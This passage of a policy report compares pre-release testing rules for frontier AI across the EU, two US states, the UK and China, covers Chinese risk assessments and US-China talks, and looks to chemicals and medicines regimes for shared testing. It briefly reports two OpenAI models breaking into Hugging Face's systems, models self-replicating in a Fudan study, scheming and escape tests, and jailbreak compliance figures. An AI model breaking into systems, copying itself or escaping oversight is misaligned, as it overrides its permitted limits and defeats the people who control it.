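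Days before enforcement began, the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff members (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is enough to read Model Reports closely, but probably not to repeat every company's biology and cyber tests. The Office also depends on companies to tell it about problems. After two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post (高).

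Signing the Code is optional, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. It could use different tests, which would make its results harder to compare with those of signatories. The AI Office chairs a taskforce for signatories that is meant to help them apply the Code consistently, according to the Commission's official page on the Code.

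### California and New York

No federal law requires the company to test its model for dangerous capabilities. The classified NSA benchmark is part of a voluntary programme. The binding American rules come from two states, and only California's apply on 15 December.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its strictest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they set thresholds, assess catastrophic risk and use third parties. By the time they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

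California's law doesn't prescribe any particular test, and a company could truthfully report that no outsider was involved. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to follow its own framework or makes a materially false statement about it. The law therefore gives companies some reason to promise less, because a company that promised a laboratory uplift trial before release would be in violation if it skipped the trial, while one that promised only a multiple-choice test would just have to run that test.

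New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The company would not need a transparency report under the Act for its December launch, but would need one if it released a substantially modified version in January. To keep operating the model in New York, it would also have to file a statement with the state's Department of Financial Services giving its ownership and contacts, and pay a share of the new oversight office's costs.

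Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' frameworks and transparency reports as identical, but the wording differs slightly. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that New York's office also has a broad power to write further rules, which California's agency lacks. The two states' reports could therefore diverge later.

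Neither state automatically receives the full evidence. Companies can redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security, but must keep the unredacted versions for five years. The original RAISE Act would have given New York's attorney general access to the unredacted safety protocol, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Legislators also dropped a requirement for third-party audits before the bill passed.

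Federal law could still pre-empt, or override, the California and New York laws. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine wrote in spring 2026 that they could be prime targets. The president had told federal agencies by executive order to challenge burdensome state AI laws, and had called in a policy framework for pre-empting state rules on AI development. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so overturning one would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. Neither Congress nor a court seems to have overturned either law by early December 2026.

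### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the owner of xAI, signed the Accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the Accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Amazon and Microsoft, which also have frontier safety frameworks, are not signatories.

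*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews. The minimum standards are due by 31 January 2027. A developer could therefore release a model on 15 December before it had an auditor, and about six weeks before the auditor had a common standard to apply.

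An audit under the Accord, like ISO/IEC 42001 certification, doesn't have to include a test of the model. The January standards could specify whether auditors must repeat some tests or only inspect records.

Another concern is who audits the auditors, which Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls a loophole in the deal. Desai's company sells accredited AI assurance services and would benefit from stricter accreditation, but the point is sound. If six companies hire six auditors with different methods, a clean audit of one model would be little help in comparing it with another.

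Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering giving the Accord legal force. However, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the signing to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

### The United Kingdom

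In Britain the company doesn't have to test the model for dangerous capabilities or show it to anyone before release. Other laws, such as data protection law, apply to the chatbot but don't require such a test.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) can test the model if the developer agrees, and leading developers have often given it early access. AISI and the developer negotiate how long the tests last, which version AISI receives and what it may publish. If AISI found that the model could complete a difficult attack on a company network, it could tell the developer and ministers, but it would have no power to stop the release.

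In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models. No government bill to do this seems to have reached Parliament by early December 2026, so giving AISI access will remain voluntary for this release, and a developer that expected an embarrassing result could decline. If AISI does get access, it may learn more about the model than any authority with legal powers, because it has experienced testers and can work with the model itself rather than a report about it.

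### China

China's binding rules are strict about public launches. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, regulators apply these requirements to public chatbots. The company would submit its documents through a provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which can run its own tests on the chatbot. A foreign company would probably also need a Chinese partner.

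A 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, which became the basis for a national standard, describes the assessment. The developer writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, which range from threats to state power to discrimination and breaches of privacy. It then tests the model on a sample of at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it ought to answer.

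China is thus the only one of the four jurisdictions with official numerical pass marks, but they measure the chatbot's answers rather than the model's capabilities. A model that could explain how to make a pathogen but reliably refused to would pass. The marks would also be poorly suited to weapons risks, because a 90% pass rate on 1,000 questions allows 100 unacceptable answers, and even one answer with complete instructions for a weapon could be too dangerous to allow.

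None of these binding rules appears to require a test for CBRN or cyber capability. The 2024 document told developers to pay attention to the possible use of AI for malware and for biological or chemical weapons, but set no test for either. Voluntary Chinese frameworks go further.

Separate rules in force since September 2025 require visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden ones in its metadata. If the company launched without completing the filing, regulators could order it to suspend the service, or block the service if it operated from abroad.

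### Conflicts and duplication

Direct conflicts are rare because most of these rules require disclosure, and a company can usually comply with all of them by meeting the most demanding one. The clearest exception is political content. Chinese rules require the chatbot to avoid material that the authorities consider a threat to the state, while under the EU Code, developers consider risks to freedom of expression when they identify systemic risks. The company would almost certainly build a separate Chinese version, and that version's refusals and content scores would be weak evidence of how the European version behaves. Tests of the underlying model with its safeguards off could still apply to both versions if the extra training for China hadn't changed the model's abilities much.

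Secrecy laws could cause another conflict. The AI Office expects an unredacted Model Report, but American law may forbid the company to share a classified result from the NSA. The Code avoids a direct conflict by allowing redactions that national security laws require, but the AI Office could then be judging the model's hacking ability without the most relevant evidence.

Duplication is more common, especially in incident reporting. Suppose the company loses control of the model in February 2027, causing a death. It would have 72 hours to tell New York, 10 days to tell the AI Office and 15 days to tell California. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states would require the company to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. One early report could contain most of the necessary facts, but the company would have to send it several times. Both states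 can accept equivalent federal reporting rules if any exist.

The definitions of a reportable incident differ more than the reporting deadlines. If thieves copied the model's weights and nobody was hurt, the company would have five days to tell the AI Office. Neither state would normally require a report, because theft of the weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury.

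Labelling requirements are also duplicated. Since August 2026 the EU has required machine-readable marks on AI-generated content and visible labels on deepfakes, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). China's rules have a similar aim, so the company could meet both with one system if the technical formats were compatible.

### Where nobody requires a test

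None of the four jurisdictions requires its own authorities to test the model for dangerous capabilities before release. The EU may test it, the UK and the US may do so if the company agrees, and Chinese regulators check the content it generates. The four also don't require a controlled uplift trial, even though many developers' thresholds depend on uplift. The Code lists such studies as one possible method.

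The American state laws also have a gap in cybersecurity. They define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". An attack on a power grid might therefore fall outside the definition if a criminal closely directed the model while it found and exploited the grid's flaws. The EU's definition covers both autonomous and human-directed attacks because it includes enabling people to carry out large attacks.

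Other gaps depend on the size of the model or developer. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would come under the EU's rules but neither state's. A developer with a larger model and revenue of $400 million would have to publish basic facts such as the model's intended uses, but not an assessment of catastrophic risk. Smaller developers with efficient training methods could build dangerous models without reaching either the computing or the revenue threshold. California's legislators anticipated this and required the state's technology department to review the definitions every year from 2027.

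Manipulation is a specified risk only in the EU. A company could drop its manipulation tests without breaking any Californian or British rule, unless it had committed to them in its published framework.

### One file of evidence for four authorities

The company could avoid much of the repetition by keeping one file and giving each authority the parts it needs.

| Evidence | EU | California and New York | UK | China |
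|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk scenarios | Required | Useful background | Useful to AISI | Not required |
| CBRN and cyber results, with settings and samples | Required in full | Summary of the assessment | Useful to AISI | Not required |
| Tests of safeguards under attack | Required in full | Summary, if part of the framework | Useful to AISI | Partly relevant to refusal tests |
| Outside evaluators' work | Required, with exceptions | Extent of involvement | Useful to AISI | Not required |
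| Manipulation tests | Required | Not required | Useful to AISI | Not required |
| Chinese content and refusal tests | Not required | Not required | Not required | Required |

The EU Model Report is the natural starting point because it has to be the most detailed. The company could write California's summaries from it, and California law allows it to publish them within a larger document such as a system card. It could reuse the same summaries in New York from January. The main addition for both states would be regular confidential summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from using models inside the company.

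Developers already have examples of such a file to follow. METR (2025) has produced a sample safety framework that marks which parts come from which measure of the EU Code, and OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework for both California and the EU.

In Britain, AISI would still want access to the model, but it could use the file to avoid repeating simple tests and concentrate on doubtful ones. In China, the file would hardly help. The company could reuse its description of the model and perhaps some refusal tests, but it would have to write the question bank and run the content tests separately. One file could therefore serve three of the four jurisdictions fairly well. Whether any authority may rely on tests done for another is a separate legal question.

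The file would be most useful if it included a record of every attempt at every task. The AI Office and AISI could then use the same runs to calculate success rates for different numbers of attempts, and the company wouldn't have to test the model twice.

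## China's part in aligning frontier AI assessment

China's binding rules don't require tests for dangerous capabilities, so Chinese work on such tests is voluntary. Much of it uses methods that British or American testers would recognise, but the two sides have few ways to compare results.

### Who assesses frontier risk in China

China has no single body that does the work AISI does in Britain. The nearest equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which several research institutions launched around the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) calls it China's self-described counterpart to the AI safety institutes. According to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*, the association's website presents it as "representing China in dialogue and collaboration" with institutes abroad.

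The association is a coalition whose Mandarin name literally means "network", according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* Its address and phone number are at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Two of its members, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, evaluate AI systems for risks. A foreign institute trying to trace a discrepancy in a test would therefore probably have to work with the member that ran it.

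China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, set the content tests for chatbots and also publishes voluntary guidance on wider AI risks. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, helped Shanghai AI Laboratory write a framework for frontier risks and monitors models from around the world.

### Yellow lines, red lines and five levels of risk

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. It uses a yellow line as an early warning and a red line to mark a risk it treats as intolerable. Models below the yellow line are in a green zone and are suitable for routine release with monitoring. In the yellow zone, developers should strengthen safeguards and control who can use the model. In the red zone, they should suspend development, release or both.

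The red line resembles OpenAI's Critical threshold, since both can stop development. But OpenAI's threshold depends on what the model can do, while the Shanghai framework also considers where the model runs and who might misuse it. A model that can break into well-defended networks but runs only on an isolated computer could be Critical under OpenAI's definition and still fall short of the red line. To compare the two results, a reader would need to see the Shanghai assessors' judgment of capability separately from their judgment of those other factors.

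TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, covers many more risks, from faulty training data to effects on employment. These risks include the loss of control over knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and AI systems escaping human control. The framework grades risk on five levels, from low to extremely serious, according to the system's use, its level of intelligence and the scale of its deployment. It does not specify which test scores correspond to which level. If a Chinese developer followed it and a Western developer followed its own framework, they could still be unable to place each other's models on their own scales.

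### What Chinese testers have found

Shanghai AI Laboratory applied its framework to a range of Chinese and foreign models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). No model crossed a red line. The table gives the verdicts for six of the seven risk areas and shows which of them the laboratory's February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), covered again. The update did not cover the seventh area, collusion.

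| Risk area | Verdict in July 2025 | In the 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | No model over the yellow line | Yes |
| Biological and chemical risks | Most models possibly in the yellow zone | No |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models in the yellow zone | Yes |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Most models green, several reasoning models yellow | Yes |
| Uncontrolled AI research | No model over the yellow line | Yes |
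| Self-replication | Most models green, several reasoning models yellow | Yes |

Shanghai AI Laboratory's biological assessment is the easiest to compare with a Western one. The laboratory could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone, and it wanted detailed threat modelling before it claimed more. In the same month, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. The evidence was similarly inconclusive in both cases, but only OpenAI's assessment triggered safeguards, because OpenAI was assessing its own product. Shanghai AI Laboratory was mostly assessing other developers' models, and those developers had not agreed to act on its results.

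The 2026 update adds 17 complex scenarios to PACEbench, a hacking benchmark, and tests whether models try to escape their environment. But it leaves out biological and chemical weapons, which are among the risks that Chinese and Western frameworks most clearly share.

Even Chinese testers don't agree on where the red lines are. In December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai published *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They gave two open-weight models tools for controlling a computer and told them to create a separate, working copy of themselves. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in 50% of trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B in 90%. The Fudan team concluded that both had crossed the line. Seven months later, Shanghai AI Laboratory reported that no model had crossed its own red line for self-replication. The two teams had evidently put the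 line in different places, so the later result doesn't show that models had become safer.

Concordia AI's monitoring platform is more useful for comparisons over time. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, it tracks cyber offence, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Its first report covers the third quarter of 2025. Concordia built the platform because developers' own assessments aren't standardised or independently checked, and occasional outside tests don't show trends.

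Chinese testers are at a disadvantage when testing American models. They can download Chinese models with open weights, but they presumably have to test Claude or GPT through the public service, where a refusal can look like a lack of ability. American government testers can get versions without the safeguards that cause refusals. So even if both countries used the same hacking test, the Chinese results would tend to make the American models look weaker than the American results would.

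### American tests of DeepSeek

CAISI, the US centre, published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in autumn 2025. The evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks and found the largest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

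The dispute over this evaluation was as much about motive as method. CAISI also compared the models' cost and popularity and measured how often they repeated Chinese government narratives. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the work as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". In *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025), the AI developer Eric Hartford accused the agency of turning ordinary weaknesses in an open model into a security scare. Whatever the motive, the jailbreak figures are relevant to assessing danger, but a model's popularity is not evidence of its capabilities.

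Political content is even harder to assess in a way both governments would accept. In a later evaluation, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Chinese regulators require some of the refusals that CAISI counts as censorship. If CAISI published its political findings separately, Chinese readers would have less reason to dismiss its findings on hacking.

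The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026 led to a more technical dispute. CAISI (2026) estimated that V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models, but reported that, on DeepSeek's own figures, it matched models that were only two months old. DeepSeek's technical paper made a more modest claim, putting V4 about three to six months behind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The two overall estimates therefore differed by about two to five months.

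Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. V4 did worse on several benchmarks that DeepSeek had not reported, including a private programming test that CAISI built. CAISI says it chose its benchmarks in advance and did not select them based on results. This is a good defence against the charge of picking unfavourable tests, although outsiders can't inspect the private questions.

CAISI combined the scores with a statistical model from educational testing. It treats each AI model as a student and each task as an exam question, and estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulty together. On its scale, a lead of 200 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by three. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are higher by a factor of

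3^(460/200) ≈ 12.5.

On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 would be expected to succeed about 7% of the time, since 1 / (1 + 12.5) ≈ 0.07.

That average weights hacking and four other fields equally, but the gap varies greatly among them. On CAISI's hacking benchmark, V4 scored an estimated 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%. On FrontierScience, which covers physics, chemistry and biology, V4 scored 74%, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. Neither benchmark measures help with weapons, but an official who assumed that Chinese models were eight months behind in every dangerous field could be badly wrong about biology.

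### A joint British and American test of Kimi K3

In July 2026, Britain and the United States jointly tested Kimi K3, the newest model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. One of them, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser to measure how far a model gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at hacking in June. But Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, which the leading models did on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

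In the other test, the model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Two of the strongest models had completed it in six and seven of their attempts.

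One success in ten attempts shows that Kimi K3 can do this, but the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is wide, from under 1% to about 45%. The average number of steps is better evidence that it trails the leaders. The institutes also acknowledge that the network had no active defenders and that they ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

The testers ran the American models with safeguards disabled. Kimi K3's safeguards were on, but they didn't stop it from attempting attacks. The comparison of abilities is therefore reasonably fair. It also shows a difference in what ordinary users can do, because the public versions of the American models have safeguards on.

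### Summits, scientists and companies

China signed the declaration at Bletchley Park in 2023 but has never belonged to the Network. It sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing to the Paris summit in 2025 as Xi Jinping's special envoy, according to Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*. China endorsed that summit's final statement, while Britain and the United States declined to.

Chinese experts take part more regularly than their government does. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) covers testing and deployment, among other subjects. Its steering committee includes Brian Tse of Concordia AI, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and the computer scientist Andrew Yao, along with Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum. Tsinghua also describes a workshop on standards and the role of AI safety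 institutions with more than 70 participants, including members of British, American, Singaporean and South Korean delegations. These contacts can spread ideas about methods, but the participants can't commit their governments to anything.

Among Chinese companies, Zhipu AI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit, and 01.AI and MiniMax joined later. Signatories promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds for severe risks, but none of the twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 came from a Chinese company. Within China, 17 companies have endorsed a separate set of AI safety commitments (Concordia AI, 2025). A single threshold published by DeepSeek or Moonshot would be more useful to foreign assessors than another company signing a commitment.

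### Official talks with Washington

The Biden administration held one round of official AI talks with China, in Geneva in May 2024. AI came up again at the Beijing summit in May 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). In September, the two governments held an AI dialogue within their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

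Xi's state visit to Washington later that month produced a more formal agreement. Both governments announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses AI.

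Bessent went further on 10 November, saying he expects the two countries to compare how they review advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). This is the closest the official talks have come to capability assessment. However, because China's official review covers content and the classified American benchmark covers hacking, officials could explain their procedures to each other but not compare results.

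The incident channel also needs a threshold for which events are serious enough to report. A week after Bessent's speech, the talks had not yet taken place, and neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

### Shanghai's new organisation and the export rules

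China has also created its own forum. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Besides China, the founding members Xinhua names are Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia, none of which belongs to the Network. The stated aim is AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi has presented the organisation as an answer to the call of the Global South.

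The organisation could give countries without testing institutes a say in AI governance. If it develops its own test methods, though, it and the Network could issue two separate sets of international guidance. This would be less likely if the organisation started from the Network's published guide, which anyone can use.

Official Chinese language on extreme risks has moved closer to that of Western researchers. In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the practical challenges of global AI governance. The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay is evidence that the subject is acceptable in Beijing,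 but it doesn't commit any laboratory to testing.

The export controls that China's commerce and science ministries proposed in October 2026 could affect exchange more directly. The draft covers 23 AI technologies and is partly meant to address the risk that AI could escape control or spread improperly, EconoTimes reports. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, it applies to the deployment of restricted models overseas but not to access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, and it exempts technology that is already public. Foreign institutes could therefore go on testing Chinese models much as they do now, but a Chinese developer might need a licence to install an unreleased model on AISI's own machines, a kind of early access that the institutes lack.

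### Should China be included?

The best argument for including China is that its models are already used around the world. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't recall them. Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July. If they had found a severe danger, they would have had four days to persuade Moonshot, a Beijing company, to change its plans. An agreed test before release and a known contact at Moonshot would have given them a better chance.

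In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports former American officials' argument that safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. The argument may persuade sceptics in Congress, but it also gives Beijing a reason to reveal as little as possible.

The main argument against including China is that sharing weapons-related test questions with a rival carries many of the same risks as publishing them, and that sharing elicitation techniques could make the rival's models more capable. A government could also use a joint result for propaganda, or exaggerate the danger of a rival's models to win customers for its own companies.

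Mistrust makes these risks harder to manage. American officials accuse Chinese companies of stealing AI technology, although experts still see room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). In June 2026, Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America the "superhero" and China the "supervillain" of the AI contest (*US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn*, 2026). Sharing a sensitive test with China would therefore carry political as well as technical risks for an institute.

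*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines which work is safe enough to share, considering whether cooperation on a topic would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or create opportunities for harm. It finds the most promise in shared protocols and in verification, meaning ways to check that the other side is keeping an agreement.

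By those criteria, testers could share methods for reading logs and rules for reporting the number of attempts, the token budget and the state of the safeguards, but not weapons questions or the strongest elicitation techniques. CAISI and Shanghai AI Laboratory could start by running the same harmless public benchmark on one Chinese and one American open-weight model, then exchange code and logs, as three of the Network's members did in their 2024 pilot. The exercise would require no unreleased models, and it would show how much of the disagreement over a model like DeepSeek V4 comes from differences between the testers.

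## How chemicals, medicines and vehicles came to share test results

Two countries could run the same harmless benchmark to find out whether their AI testers get matching results. Regulators of chemicals, medicines and vehicles passed that stage long ago and now rely on much of each other's work without repeating it. Several proposals would copy their arrangements for AI. The arrangements differ mainly in what one country accepts from another, which may be test data, a factory inspection or a finished approval.

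| | Chemicals: OECD data system | Medicines: common guidelines | Medicines: EU–US inspections | Vehicles: UN 1958 Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What others accept | Safety test data | Nothing automatically, but most of an application can be the same | Factory inspections | Approvals of vehicle types and parts |
| What creates trust | Common test methods, inspected laboratories, evaluated inspectorates | Guidelines that regulators and industry write together | Audits of each other's inspectorates | Common tests and pass marks, checks on production |
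| What stays national | Which tests to require, what the results mean, whether to allow the product | The decision on each medicine | The decision on each medicine, and the right to inspect anyway | Which regulations to apply |
| Who was left out at first | Countries outside the OECD | Regulators outside Europe, Japan and the US | Several EU countries, and some kinds of medicine | Most countries outside Europe |
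| A failure or dispute | A rejected American study | Opposite verdicts on an Alzheimer's drug | A first agreement that stalled | Diesel cars that passed only in the laboratory |

### Chemicals: accepting the data

The system for sharing chemical test results grew out of fraud. In the 1970s, American regulators investigated Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, a contract laboratory that did much of the country's toxicology testing. *Pesticide Safety* (2014), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, says the regulators found untrained staff, poor records and invented data, including results for rats that the laboratory had already reported dead. They threw out several hundred studies, and hundreds of chemicals needed new tests.

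The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) responded with rules called Good Laboratory Practice (GLP). The OECD based its own version on them, as Schmidtsdorff and Strüh recount in *35 Years of GLP in Germany* (2026). GLP governs how a laboratory plans, performs, records and archives a study. Each study needs a written plan and a named director who is responsible for the study. Staff who don't work on the study check that it follows the rules, and the laboratory keeps the raw data so that an inspector can later reconstruct what happened.

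In the OECD's *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981), members agreed to accept data from each other's laboratories if the tests followed OECD methods and GLP. This is a legal duty, since decisions of the OECD's governing council bind every member that doesn't abstain, as the OECD explains. The system now has three conditions, according to the OECD:

- The study followed the OECD's test guidelines and GLP.
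- A national inspection programme has inspected the laboratory.
- The OECD has successfully evaluated that inspection programme.

The second and third conditions come from the OECD's *Décision-Recommandation du Conseil sur le respect des principes de bonnes pratiques* (1989), which required members to set up inspection programmes and to recognise each other's assurance that a laboratory had followed GLP. A country with justified doubts can ask for information about a foreign laboratory or a particular study.

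Suppose a company tests a new pesticide on rats in Germany and finds liver damage at high doses. Japan has to accept the study, so the company doesn't need to repeat it. But Japan can require another test that Germany doesn't, judge the liver damage more serious than Germany does, and ban the pesticide.

The system's guidelines contain more than 160 test methods, and the OECD has updated them almost every year. Since 2018 its chemicals committee has been able to make these changes itself, because they are purely technical. The duty to accept data has therefore stayed the same for 45 years while the list of tests has kept changing.

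The OECD's latest estimate of the savings, from 2019, is about €309 million a year after costs. The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* shows that about two-thirds of this comes from pesticides. Companies introduce about 11 new pesticides a year, spend €21.5 million on testing each one, and sell them in an average of 3.5 regions. The OECD assumes that without the system, regulators in the other 2.5 regions would reject 35% of the data:

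11 × €21.5 million × 2.5 × 0.35 ≈ €207 million.

The 35% rejection rate comes from surveys of the industries that benefit, and nobody can observe how regulators would behave without the system. If they rejected only 10%, the saving on pesticides would fall to about €59 million. The OECD considers 35% conservative because countries would probably reject more of the data from unfamiliar methods. Even €59 million is about seven times the €8.4 million a year that the OECD's whole chemicals programme costs.

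### What happens when inspections lapse

The system depends on each country paying for enough inspectors. From 2009 to 2013, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) inspected between 51 and 80 laboratories a year, out of roughly 1,400 that had done pesticide studies for it, while its inspection staff fell from eight to four. At 80 a year, inspecting them all would take more than 17 years. An OECD official told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) that most participating countries inspect their laboratories about every two years.

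According to a senior employee of a US laboratory, the Netherlands rejected an American study in 2011 because the EPA had never inspected the laboratory that produced it. A European laboratory had to repeat the study, although the EPA had already received it. The Dutch were entitled to reject the study because it failed the second condition, but nobody had shown that its results were wrong.

Outside evaluation can prevent this, as it did in Germany. After OECD evaluators recommended more frequent inspections, Germany in 2011 shortened the interval at which laboratories must apply for reinspection from four years to three. Schmidtsdorff and Strüh, who work for the German federal office that coordinates these inspections, found that the actual intervals between inspections became much shorter and more regular.

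A more basic limitation of GLP is that a laboratory can follow every rule and still miss a hazard because its method isn't sensitive enough. Inspection of a laboratory is therefore good evidence that a test took place as described, but weak evidence that it was the right test. *Good Laboratory Practices* (Myers, vom Saal and colleagues, 2009) describes the original purpose of GLP as setting record-keeping standards that make fraud less likely. The paper defends an earlier article, which argued that regulators shouldn't prefer studies of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, merely because they followed GLP.

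Countries outside the OECD could not join until 1997, and the terms favour existing members. The OECD explains that a candidate has to accept other participants' data while it builds its own inspection programme, but the others don't have to accept its data until the OECD has approved that programme. Seven non-members have completed the process: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand. In 2025 the system covered 45 countries with about 40% of the world's population.

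China is the largest non-participant, although it once held talks about joining, according to JD Supra. German inspectors monitor three laboratories in China so that German regulators can use the laboratories' studies, but other countries have no duty to accept those studies.

### Medicines: one application, separate decisions

Before 1990, a company that wanted to sell a medicine in Europe, Japan and the United States had to meet three sets of technical requirements. Regulators and industry associations from the three regions founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) to reduce the differences between them. Its guidelines cover subjects such as how long a medicine stays stable in storage, how to test it on animals and how to run a clinical trial. Industry helps write the guidelines, but the regulators decide the final text and put it into effect under their own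 laws.

In 2000, the ICH also agreed on a common format for applications. Four of its five parts are largely the same everywhere. They cover summaries, manufacturing quality, animal and laboratory studies, and clinical trials. The fifth contains forms and information specific to each region. A company can therefore write most of its application once, but each regulator still reviews the evidence and makes its own decision.

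Regulators who agree on what trials measured can still reach opposite conclusions because they accept different amounts of uncertainty, as happened with the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm. In June 2021 the FDA approved it because it removed amyloid plaques from the brain, which the agency thought was reasonably likely to help patients. Six months later, the European Medicines Agency's expert committee recommended refusing it, finding that the two main trials conflicted and that nobody had established a link between removing the plaques and patients getting better.

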